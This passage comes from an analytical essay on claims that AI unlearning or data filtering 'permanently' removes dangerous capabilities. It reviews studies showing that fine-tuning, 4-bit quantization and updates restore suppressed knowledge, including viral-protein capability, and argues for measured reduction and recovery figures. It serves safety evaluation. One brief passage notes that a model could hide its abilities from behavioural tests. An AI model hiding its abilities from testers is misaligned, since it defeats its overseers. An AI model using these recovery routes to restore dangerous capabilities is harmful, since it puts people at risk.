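The $47–79 figure is for the most expensive case in the study. In the model with 650 million weights, restoring the capability for proteins from viruses that most concern biosecurity specialists took about a third as much computing as for the group that needed the most. A developer who quoted only the highest figure would overstate the cost of restoring the part of the capability that matters most.

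Recovery here means an average across mutation tests. After the full run of fine-tuning, some individual results still differed from the unfiltered model's by up to 0.136 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. But the recovery extended beyond this one measure. When Maiwald and colleagues trained both models further on laboratory data about mutations, the two performed almost equally well. Restoring the capability only slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins.

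Training on permitted data also restored some of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins only, and its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so when both models were fine-tuned, the gap between them shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth. On a second set of viral tests, fine-tuning the filtered model closed 33% of its gap to the original unfiltered model.

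EleutherAI's filtered models gained nothing from harmless fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning used general text. The protein model was fine-tuned on the same task that the test measured, and part of that skill carries over from other proteins to viral ones. Testers who fine-tune a filtered model only on unrelated data could miss this kind of recovery.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. They used one family of models and trained it for less than a third as many steps as the original developers had. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning, and more efficient methods may exist. Nobody has established how changes in their proxy scores relate to the danger of misuse.

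The dollar figures also leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public. The figures don't account for skill either, and some people who might misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune one. That barrier may be falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help from language models among the ways people could remove safeguards from biological models, and describes filtering as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking it.

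### Do larger models cost more to restore?

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but this depends heavily on which part of the trend continues. If the cost grew in proportion to size, as it roughly did between the two largest models, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost $4,700 to $7,900. If it grew as steeply as it did between 150 million and 650 million weights, the cost would exceed $50,000. We can't tell which estimate is right from five model sizes, each trained once.

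Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their pretraining, but in the protein models that share rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind.

The disagreement comes partly from how each team set up pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so a rising share means that recovery took more tokens. The rise is clear between 150 million and 650 million weights. It is not clear between 650 million and 3 billion, because the larger model uses about four times as much computing per token, and the two ranges overlap once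 that is taken into account.

*DETER* (2026) reports another test on medical text, using filtered models with 113 million to about a billion weights. All of them caught up with their unfiltered counterparts. The largest needed about a quarter fewer tokens than the smallest, but it was nine times the size, so each token took more computing and the total rose roughly sevenfold. Larger models therefore needed more computing in both *DETER* and the protein study, but the amount of data they needed fell in *DETER* and rose in the protein study. If EleutherAI is right that data is the main obstacle for an attacker, this difference matters more than the shared rise in computing.

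### Genome models

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a 2025 study of the seven-billion-weight version. Fine-tuning on a small set of related sequences took under an hour on one processor, and the model then predicted the excluded kind of sequence about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data.

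The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Evo 2's internal signals, without changing the model. It predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. Wei and colleagues conclude that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". That wording is misleading for a filtered model. Unless the filter missed something, Evo 2 never had the viral data, so the signals probably came from what it learned about other organisms. A perfect filter would leave them in place. The predictions were also poor, with a correlation of about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse.

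Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that had been excluded from its training data, and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The study that Wei and colleagues describe has the same gap, because it compared Evo 2 only with harmless sequences and a different model. Both studies show that a filtered genome model can gain ability with few resources, but neither can show what share of the lost ability came back.

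## What "permanent" can mean for a model and how to measure it

Hair regrows with time even if no one touches the follicle, so the FDA can define permanence by counting hairs at 6, 9 and 12 months. A stored model's weights, however, are numbers in a file that stay the same until someone changes them. A developer who tests a treated model, stores it for a year and then retests it will learn nothing new, because the score will be the same, apart from any randomness in how the model picks its answers.

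A model regains a lost capability because someone trains it further, compresses it, updates it, puts the missing material in the prompt or finds a better way to elicit the capability. A "permanent" reduction can therefore only mean one that persists through a stated list of such changes, each up to a stated amount. That list is the test horizon for a model, as the growth cycle is for hair.

### What takes the place of time

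Quantization stores each of a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. People routinely quantize models without intending to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had unlearned a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight. Quantization to 8 bits hardly changed the amount retained.

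This happens because compression rounds the weights, and a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If the largest weight in a block is 200, those values are 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 3 to 5. Both numbers round to 0, so compression cancels the change. At 8 bits the values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 5 round to different values and the change remains. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities change the weights only slightly, so 4-bit rounding undoes much of the unlearning.

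Zhang and colleagues also compressed a reference model that had never trained on the news articles. Its score on questions about them, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 33.1 to 36.0. One treated model's score rose from 28.9 to 50.1, close to the 54.4 that the original model scored after the same compression. Rounding the weights can't add knowledge of the articles, so the treated model's 21-point gain must have come from knowledge still in its weights. Before compression it had scored below the reference model, so a developer who tested it only then would have concluded that the unlearning was complete.

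*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures for the news articles, with 13% retained before 4-bit compression and 54% after. These aren't independent measurements, because the paper's scores for the older methods are identical to the 2024 ones. The 13% and 54% match the scores for reproducing the articles word for word. On the knowledge questions, models treated with the same methods kept 54% of the original model's score before compression and 81% after. A figure for "knowledge retained" doesn't mean much unless the developer also says what the test required the model to do.

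Newer methods withstand compression better. Wang and colleagues' method lowered one compressed model's knowledge score from 51.4 to 34.3, about the reference model's level, but it also lowered the score on material the model was meant to keep from 48.2 to 37.2. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery on WMDP at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the knowledge score by 9 points for the news articles and lowered it by 5 for the Harry Potter books. Because results vary, a developer has to test the model at each precision people are likely to use.

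People also update models for ordinary reasons. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven unlearning methods to image generators and then fine-tuned them on unrelated pictures. In one task, the models had unlearned 100 celebrities, and the update used pictures of other celebrities, which couldn't have taught a model what the unlearned ones looked like. In another, the models had unlearned violent, hateful and other unsafe content. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of test pictures that still showed the unwanted content.

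| Unlearning method | Celebrities, before and after the update | Unsafe content, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14%, 95% | 55%, 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0%, 69% | 32%, 88% |
| MACE | 4%, 39% | 28%, 32% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 65%, 67% |

UCE was the most stable method in both tasks. For the celebrities, that is a success. For unsafe content, however, the model still produced it for about two thirds of the test prompts after UCE, and the update hardly changed that. Stability alone is a poor measure when so much of the capability remains, and the FDA's definition has the same weakness because it sets no minimum reduction.

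Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an updated model could produce unlearned content that nobody had asked for. One model drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. For a simplified linear model, they proved that some unlearned content must return whenever the update moves the weights even slightly in the directions that matter for that content.

People can also train a model to restore what it lost. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares image generators that had unlearned Van Gogh's style. At the start, a detector found no trace of the style in 99% of one model's pictures and 92% of another's. After both models had 100 steps of training on pictures in that style, the figures fell to 0% and 72.5%, so the model with the better initial score lost all of its protection.

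That training adjusted only newly added weights and left the treated model's own weights unchanged. The style returned without any change to the file the developer had tested, so confirming that a file is unaltered doesn't establish that the capability is still missing. The comparison has no reference model, though, so some of the return may be new learning.

Material in the prompt changes no weights, and its effect ends when the prompt does, so a model that reads out an answer from a supplied page hasn't recovered anything it lost. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts back this way, so developers who want to prevent that use also need to filter content. Some developers would rather keep the model's ability to use supplied knowledge. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) adds a term to the unlearning objective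 that rewards the model for answering correctly when the prompt supplies the forgotten facts.

Because of the last item on the list, better methods, a claim that nobody could recover a capability needs to include a date as well as a list of what people tried. The weights of an open-weight model don't change with age, but they remain available for techniques that nobody has invented yet. A stronger technique doesn't necessarily need more compute. Yoon and colleagues found that a light form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, recovered unlearned facts faster and more fully than fine-tuning the whole model.

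### Old knowledge and new learning

If a model's score rises with further training after unlearning, the rise may come from both knowledge that unlearning left behind and new learning. The total rise matters to someone worried about misuse, but a tester has to separate the two sources to judge whether unlearning removed the knowledge.

When the training data doesn't contain the answers, as with the other celebrities, the gain can't come from new learning. The reference model that Siddiqui and colleagues trained on retained pictures gained nothing from them.

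Reference models do improve, sometimes a lot, when the training covers the missing material. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers that had never been trained on one class of picture and scored 0% on it. On a standard set of small photographs, one relearning method raised their accuracy on that class to between 20% and 89%, and another raised it to between 1% and 40%. On a harder set, the first method raised it to at least 72% in every case. If a tester had applied that method only to an unlearned model and seen it reach 80%, the result would not have been evidence of leftover knowledge.

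The order in which facts come back can also reveal leftover knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines a language model fine-tuned to match biomedical terms to their code numbers. Latent knowledge, which the model already held but did not reliably express, was the best predictor of which pairs it learned and which untrained pairs it got right. The model had not undergone unlearning beforehand, so the result gives only indirect support for reading a quick gain as a sign of leftover knowledge.

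The same experiment suggests that a recovery test can also err in the other direction, by understating how much knowledge survived unlearning. Of 43 pairs that the model already knew, those included in the fine-tuning were about 90% less likely to be lost during it than those left out. A test that retrains the model on some facts and scores it on others may therefore destroy some of the remaining knowledge while bringing out the rest, which would lower the held-out score.

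### Reduction, recovery and the same budget for a reference model

Two formulas cover most of what a developer needs to report. The first gives the initial reduction:

Initial reduction = (original score − treated score) / (original score − chance score)

The formula subtracts the chance score, 25% on a test with four options, because a model can still get those points by guessing. A reduction of 100% means that the treated model scores at chance. A reduction above 100% means that it scores below chance, and developers shouldn't read that as a more thorough removal. On 1,200 questions, a score of 20% is four standard deviations below chance, so the model must be avoiding right answers, which requires some information about which answers are right.

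The second formula gives the recovery at a budget c, where c is an amount of computing, data or money:

Recovery at c = (score at c − treated score) / (original score − treated score)

Here 0% means the treatment's effect is intact, and 100% means the model has returned to its original level of capability. "Original" refers to the untreated model before the extra training. For a filtered model, the original is the unfiltered model.

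Percentages alone can mislead when models start from different scores. Suppose an original model scores 70%, one treatment lowers that to 60% and another lowers it to 30%, and further training takes both treated models to 66%. The first model gains 6 points, recovering 60% of its loss, while the second gains 36 points, recovering 90%. By either measure the first looks more resistant, but it was more capable than the second before the further training and equally capable after it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving each model at many stages of unlearning, running the recovery test on every saved version and comparing versions that had nearly the same score before the test. A developer with only one model to report can print the raw scores next to the percentages.

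Neither formula distinguishes knowledge the model kept from knowledge it learned during the test. To tell them apart, the tester also trains a reference model with the same budget, data and method. If the treated model performs better than the reference model, the treatment left some of the old knowledge in place.

The tester can also use the reference model to decide when to stop, as someone counting hairs uses the growth cycle. Once the budget is large enough for the reference model to reach the original score, a larger budget can't reveal leftover knowledge, because a model that started with none would do as well. This limit applies only to testing for removal. For misuse, the sensible limit is the budget available to the people of concern, which may be higher or lower.

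### When the treated model relearns more slowly

If a model that relearns quickly still holds the knowledge, it is tempting to treat slow relearning as proof that the knowledge has gone. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn slowness into a single score. At each step of relearning, they measure how far the model's error on the forgotten data is above the level it would eventually reach. The relearning convergence delay is the sum of those differences:

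Delay = Σ (error after t steps − final error), for t = 0 to K

In theory the sum goes on forever, but in practice it stops after K steps. If a model's error is 60, 30, 10 and 0 points above its final level at four successive steps, its delay is the total, 100. A second model whose error is 60, 50, 40 and 30 points above its final level has a delay of 180, so it relearns more slowly.

The total doesn't show how much of the delay comes from a worse start and how much from slower improvement. A third model with differences of 30, 30, 30 and 10 also has a delay of 100, although it started with half the first model's excess error and then barely improved for three steps. Both sources of delay also appear in Tran and Woo's theory. For a convex, bowl-shaped loss, they prove that the delay is at most the starting loss above the final level, multiplied by a factor that depends on the shape of the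 loss. An unlearning method can therefore raise this limit by making the model worse at the start or by making the loss harder to minimize, and neither is quite the same as removing knowledge.

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better and design their method to lengthen it. Their score doesn't involve a reference model, so it has no value that corresponds to lacking the knowledge. A developer could add this comparison by dividing the treated model's delay by the reference model's delay under the same training. A ratio near 1 would be consistent with removal, and a ratio well below 1 would suggest leftover knowledge.

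The delay also depends on how the tester trains the model. In Tran and Woo's tests on image classifiers, their methods combined long delays with good general performance. Their test on image generators needed a different training algorithm. In that test, the versions with all of their additions produced fewer nude images than the methods they built on, but the delays were about 4% shorter. Tran and Woo attribute this small loss to the change of algorithm.

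A treated model can relearn more slowly than the reference model, as Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found with handwritten digits in *UNO*. They trained image generators, had them unlearn one class of picture, and retrained both the treated models and a reference model on 20 examples of that class. They then divided the change in how often each treated model produced the class by the change for the reference model. For faces, where the generators had unlearned men, the ratios were between 1.33 and 1.53, so the treated models had kept something of the unlearned class. For digits, where they had unlearned the digit 1, the ratios were between 0 and 0.32, so the treated models relearned more slowly than the reference model.

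A model that had never seen the digit would have a ratio of about 1, so the low ratios don't show that the digit was removed, although Mandal and Gottwald take them as a sign that unlearning had succeeded. Gradient ascent, which produced the ratio of 0, had badly damaged the quality of the model's pictures in general. But four methods that left the quality intact still had ratios between 0.26 and 0.29, so such damage can't fully explain the low ratios.

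Each ratio comes from one training run and counts of 128 pictures, which carry a sampling error of up to about 9 percentage points either way. This error is too small to explain the gap between the digit ratios and 1, but nobody knows how much a second run would differ. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports a similar case, in which the same relearning method brought reference models to 20–89% but models treated by one unlearning method to only 1–65%.

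One likely cause is that training against the forget set can make a model worse at the forgotten material than a model that never saw it. *The Unseen Threat* measures this with its own ratio, which compares how often treated and retrained classifiers recognise slightly altered copies of the forgotten images. A value above 1 indicates leftover knowledge. Gradient ascent gave values below 1 even on the unaltered images, which the paper calls over-unlearning. Such a model has to reverse this effect before it can learn the material, so it starts behind a model that never saw it.

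Slow relearning may also have a cause unrelated to what the model knows. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a developer can slow relearning without changing a model's answers. They also prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of such obstacles with modest effort.

A treated model that recovers the capability slowly can therefore be told apart from the reference model, so it fails the strict test of removal, though it may still be safer. The slowness protects people until someone finds a way around it. A developer can fairly report that the capability was slow to recover with the methods tried, but the slowness is not evidence that the model knows less than one that never saw the material.

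### A worked example

In an invented example, a model scores 70% on a four-option test of 1,200 questions before treatment and 30% after. Random guessing would score 25% on average, so the initial reduction is (70 − 30) / (70 − 25), or 40/45, which is 89%.

The tester then fine-tunes the treated model on text about the subject for 1, 10 and 100 GPU-hours and gives a reference model the same training. The reference model starts at 25%. The last column shows the recovery formula's results for the reference model, calculated with the treated model's 30% as the starting point so that both models are on the same scale.

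| Budget | Treated model's score | Recovery | Reference model's score | Reference model on the recovery scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU-hour | 34% | 10% | 28% | −5% |
| 10 GPU-hours | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 GPU-hours | 66% | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The treatment looks very good at first and rather poor after 100 GPU-hours of extra training. But a model with no earlier knowledge reaches 75% on the same budget, so most of the treated model's 90% could be new learning. The clearest sign of leftover knowledge is at 10 GPU-hours, where the treated model is 10 points ahead, twice its lead before the extra training.

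Someone worried about misuse may not care whether the model retained the material or learned it again, because a model that scores 66% is equally useful to an attacker either way. The developer can tell that person that 100 GPU-hours were enough to reach that score. The reference column matters more to someone who wants to know whether the treatment removed the knowledge.

The developer can also state how much compute it took to recover the capability. In these tests, ten GPU-hours were enough to restore half of the lost score and one was not, so the minimum needed was somewhere between the two. Checking at more points in between would narrow the range.

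Sampling error affects some of these figures more than others. With 1,200 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,200), or about 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 27.4% to 32.6%. If the treated model's true score were anywhere in that range, and the other scores were exact, the reduction would be between 83% and 95%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

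The 10% recovery after one GPU-hour is much less certain. It depends on a rise of only 4 points, with an error of about 3.7 points either way if the two tests are independent, so the recovery could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Asking the same questions both times and comparing the answers one by one would usually narrow this range. The treated model's lead over the reference model is more certain. It is 6, 10 and 6 points at the three budgets, with an error of about 4 points, so even the smaller leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

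These ranges account only for the choice of questions. Another fine-tuning run on the same data might produce a score several points higher or lower. To measure that variation, the tester has to repeat the training, because adding questions won't reveal it.

### Putting the result into a claim

A developer who tried several recovery methods on this model should report the result of the strongest one, not an average of the recovery curves, because anyone who wants the capability back will use whichever method works best. The claim should also name the other methods so that readers can see what the developer tried and what it left out.

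Budgets are better stated in computation than in money. To convert their measurements into dollars, Maiwald and colleagues had to assume a rental price and a processor speed of 34% of the maximum, and both figures will change. GPU-hours have a milder version of this problem because newer processors do more in an hour, so a full report would also name the processor.

Suppose the developer of the invented model had also tried 4-bit compression and an ordinary update on unrelated text, and both had restored less than the fine-tuning did. Its claim could read:

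> Treatment lowered this model's score on a 1,200-question proxy benchmark from 70% to 30%. Guessing scores 25%, so the score above chance fell by 89%. Tests completed in November 2026 covered 4-bit compression, an update on unrelated text and up to 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text about the subject restored the most, recovering 10% of the lost score after 1 GPU-hour, 50% after 10 and 90% after 100. The same fine-tuning brought a reference model to scores of 28%, 40% and 60%.

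## The case for a reduction standard, premise by premise

The claim for the invented model is much longer than "permanently removed", and less comforting. The argument that developers should use it anyway has four premises:

1. No available test shows that nobody can recover a capability.
2. A claim should say no more than its evidence supports.
3. Developers can measure a reduction, and recovery over a stated test horizon.
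4. People who rely on the claim decide better with those figures than with the word "removed".

If all four premises hold, developers should replace the claim of permanent removal with a claim of measured reduction. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it depends on how readers use the figures.

### What failed recoveries prove

After a hundred failed attempts to recover a capability, the next could still succeed and refute the claim that the capability is gone for good. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves a version of this for tests that only query a model. Any finite list of test inputs leaves gaps, so someone can build a network that keeps the capability only inside one gap and passes every test on the list. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help unless the tester also chooses at random.

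They deliberately built such a network, with two inputs, to fool tests. Testing it on a grid of 40,401 points revealed no trace of the skill, but a solver, a program that analyzes the weights directly, found that the skill remained in a band 0.0006 wide. They then searched 160 networks with four or five inputs, all produced by ordinary training. In three of them, the skill had survived an edit meant to disable it, even though the edited network passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones.

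The same paper also contains proofs that a skill is absent for every input in a region, which no list of tests could establish. The largest network they cover is a two-layer transformer (the design behind language models) only 64 units wide. The proofs need an exact definition of the skill, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful capabilities have no such definition. The proofs also apply to one fixed set of weights, so fine-tuning might still restore the skill. Certified deletion can also be proved, but only as a property of a procedure. These proofs are exceptions to the claim that nobody can show removal, but they don't contradict the premise about tests.

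A model might also hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can set a lower limit on a model's ability, but cannot set an upper limit unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

### The rule of three

It may seem unfair to ask for proof that recovery is impossible. Nobody can prove that a drug never causes some rare reaction, but doctors still prescribe it because a trial can show that the reaction is rare. The usual tool for showing this is the rule of three. If each attempt to draw out a capability succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

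Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of one common benchmark, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This bound is useful for prompts like those in the benchmark, but it doesn't limit the rate on other prompts without an assumption that connects the test prompts to the ones people will use.

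An adversary breaks that connection on purpose. Uddin and colleagues' three trained networks show how badly the rule of three can then mislead. Two million random inputs failed to trigger the surviving skill, so the rule puts the share of inputs that trigger it below 1.5 in a million. That bound is correct, but the solver still found an input that worked for each network, so someone with the solver could use the skill at will.

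Recovery attempts also have to be independent, and they rarely are. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. By the same reasoning, 300 fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed are 300 trials of a single recipe and provide little evidence about other recipes. If the unit is a whole campaign, run from scratch by a fresh team, three failures only put an upper bound of 63% on the success rate, and lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 failed campaigns.

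Kaur proposes a better use for a small number of campaigns. The team first tries its methods on a model that certainly has the capability, as a positive control. If the methods succeed nine times in ten on dangerous models but only one time in ten on acceptable ones, a single failure on a new model cuts the odds that it is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. These numbers are illustrative, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports its success rate on a control. But the idea suits recovery tests well, because a failed recovery is much stronger evidence if the same procedure has restored a suppressed capability in another model. A positive control still can't provide evidence about methods that nobody has invented.

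### How far a claim may go beyond its evidence

Xu and colleagues conclude their September 2026 survey with the rule "Claims should follow the demonstrated results". Under this rule, passing a set of tests supports a claim of removal only for the access routes, conditions and times that the tests covered. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, as with Hirundo's use of "permanently". A developer also can't turn a failure into a pass by declaring the failed component out of scope.

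There is some evidence of how often models pass a test without real removal. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small language models, produced 820 unlearned versions of them and screened each version for signs that it still knew the facts. Of the 322 versions that passed, only 28% were close enough to a model that had never learned the facts to count as equivalent, allowing for the variation between retraining runs. Passing showed only that a version was "not demonstrably retaining" the facts, so a developer who reported every pass as removal would have lacked the evidence for most of those claims.

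Read strictly, though, the rule would forbid almost any useful statement. Even "the model knows less biology" goes beyond what a score on 1,200 questions shows. The sensible reading is that a developer may claim more than the tests show if it states the assumption the claim depends on, so that readers can reject the assumption. The biology claim assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the subject. "Permanently removed" assumes that no untried method would recover more than the methods the developer tried. That assumption has a poor record in unlearning. RMU and RepNoise both looked effective until someone tested them harder.

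The opposite worry is that a strict standard of evidence will reject true claims. For example, when Yang and Yeung tried a certificate with fixed thresholds on retrained reference models, only 1 of 45 passed. The thresholds were at fault, because even the original models, before any unlearning, failed the check for keeping other knowledge in 41 of 45 cases. When Yang and Yeung reset the thresholds using the reference models' results, at least one unlearned version qualified in 15 of the 45 cases. For the rest, they recommend the verdict "uncertified", which is different from "failed".

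So a model may have lost a capability even though its developer can't show it. The rule about claims governs what the developer should say in that case. It requires a developer whose model has truly lost the capability to report less than the truth. That drawback seems acceptable, since readers can't tell such a developer from one who is mistaken.

### Whether the figures measure the danger

Developers can calculate how much a capability was reduced and how much of it was recovered. But these figures may not reflect the danger readers are worried about, because the scores usually come from a proxy benchmark that tests knowledge rather than harmful action.

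*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' knowledge of biology helps novices do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers off, and the rest could use only the internet. The models did very well on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the people who had them completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

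That is 4 people against 5, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. The effect was much clearer on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in its 2026 study.

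These results make a drop in a benchmark score hard to interpret. If a model with a high score barely helped people in the laboratory, halving the score may have prevented very little harm, and a developer who advertises the reduction is taking credit for safety that was already there. The best reply is that readers can discount a measured claim because they can see which proxy was used, whereas "we removed the dangerous capability" relies on the same weak proxy without mentioning it. A developer who calls the result "a 40-point fall on a quiz about related biology" is also less likely to overrate it.

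A published figure for the compute needed to recover a capability also goes out of date when someone finds a method that needs less. If 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning restored 90% of a lost score, a better method would not change the fact that 100 GPU-hours were enough. It would only disprove a reader's inference that nothing less would work. The figure is therefore best understood as a dated upper bound, which later work can only lower. "Permanently removed" is easier to disprove, because a single recovery with little compute makes the whole claim false.

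Developers also measure recovery in different ways. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort as alternative measures, and note that there is no standard procedure for testing models by tampering with their weights. When they wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Developers can measure recovery, as the premise says, but most haven't been doing so, and measurements from different developers may not be comparable.

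### A tenth of the hair and a tenth of the danger

A customer who still has a tenth of her leg hair after treatment has received most of what she paid for, because each hair matters about as much as any other. The parts of a dangerous capability may not matter equally. Someone who has solved every problem in making a weapon except one needs a single answer, and if the model kept that answer, the 90% reduction did nothing to stop them. Under a standard that suits cosmetic results, that failure could be reported as a success.

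An average reduction doesn't show how a model's remaining correct answers are spread across questions. If a model always answered a set of questions correctly, two treatments could each lower its score to 10% in different ways. The first might leave it always right on a tenth of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while the second might leave it right one time in ten on every question. The average reduction would be the same, but a user who asked the second model any one of the questions 20 times would have an 88% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. Even if the second treatment reduced the score by 99%, a user who asked 64 times would have a 47% chance.

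In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. Most tests of unlearning record only the model's most likely answer, while deployed models usually draw their answers partly at random. Their measure samples k answers to each question and scores the most revealing one. The score rose sharply with k for almost all the methods and settings they tried. They asked three unlearned models for a Polish bus route's new number, which appeared in a news article the models were supposed to have lost. Each model's most likely answer was irrelevant text, but each gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

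The reference model, which had never seen the article, also gave 669 at least once in 64 tries. Some of what such a test finds is guesswork, so it needs a reference model as much as a recovery test does. A person who collects 64 answers also has to recognise the right one, which is easy for computer code that either runs or doesn't, but slow for a laboratory method that takes weeks to try.

The harm also depends on how much help a person needs, so a reduction can matter more or less than it appears. If a novice relies on the model for every step of a ten-step project, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the novice has about a 60% chance of finishing. If treatment lowers the model's reliability to 50% per step, that chance falls to 0.1%, making success about 600 times less likely. A specialist who needs help with only one step goes from 95% to 50% and can probably ask again,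 so the same reduction only delays them.

The average is a reasonable guide to harms that many people commit on a small scale, such as fraud, because ten successful attempts do about ten times the damage of one. It is a bad guide when a single success would cause a catastrophe.

The best reply to this objection is that it rules out reporting a percentage, but not measuring the ability that remains. A developer can report the absolute score after the strongest recovery, give the results on the most dangerous questions separately, and state the chance of at least one correct answer in a given number of tries. Saying the capability was "removed" provides none of this information. The developer would also have to say in advance how much remaining ability is too much, which the FDA's definition does not do for hair. Xu and colleagues want developers to declare such thresholds before they judge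 a test.

But finding the threshold is difficult. The most direct evidence would be a trial like Hong and colleagues' that used the treated model after someone had tried to restore the capability. By the standard formula, a trial that would reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate needs about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Few developers will run one for every model. In practice, experts will have to judge where the threshold is, and they may disagree widely about how much help a specialist needs.

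For some capabilities, buyers or officials may conclude that any remainder is too much. Then no measured reduction is good enough, and the developer has to rely on something else, such as keeping the weights private. Readers can reach that conclusion from a claim that 100 GPU-hours restored 90% of the lost capability, but not from "permanently removed". This is the strongest point in favour of the premise that figures lead to better decisions. But it assumes that people read as far as the recovery figure. Someone who sees "reduced by 89%" in a headline may be just as falsely reassured as someone who sees "removed". To settle the matter, someone would have to show each wording to a separate group of buyers or officials, for the same model, and compare their decisions.

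### Whether a weaker claim invites weaker work

"Removed" sets a demanding target. If "reduced" is also acceptable, a company whose treatment lowers a score by 5% can use the same word as one whose treatment lowers it by 95%. Requiring companies to report the figures solves that problem, but the developer usually still designs the recovery test. A short, clumsy attempt to recover the capability makes the treatment look more effective than a thorough attempt would, so a standard based on measured recovery could reward bad testing.

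There are already signs of this. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, while the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers have a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

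A positive control would help. Before trying to restore a capability in the treated model, testers could apply the same procedure to a model in which they know the capability is only suppressed, as Deeb and Roger did with their invented birthdays. If the procedure can't restore suppressed knowledge, its failure on the treated model shouldn't count as evidence. Along with a minimum budget and testers from outside the company, this control would make the measured claim harder to earn than "removed", which a developer can now write without attempting any recovery. The objection would succeed if a standard required only the developer's own figures.

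### Claims that pass to a new version

A claim about one version of a model may not hold for the next, because two versions can have the same design and nearly the same weights and still differ in what they will produce. Developers update their models often and may be tempted to carry claims over, much as laser makers do when the FDA clears a new device as equivalent to an old one.

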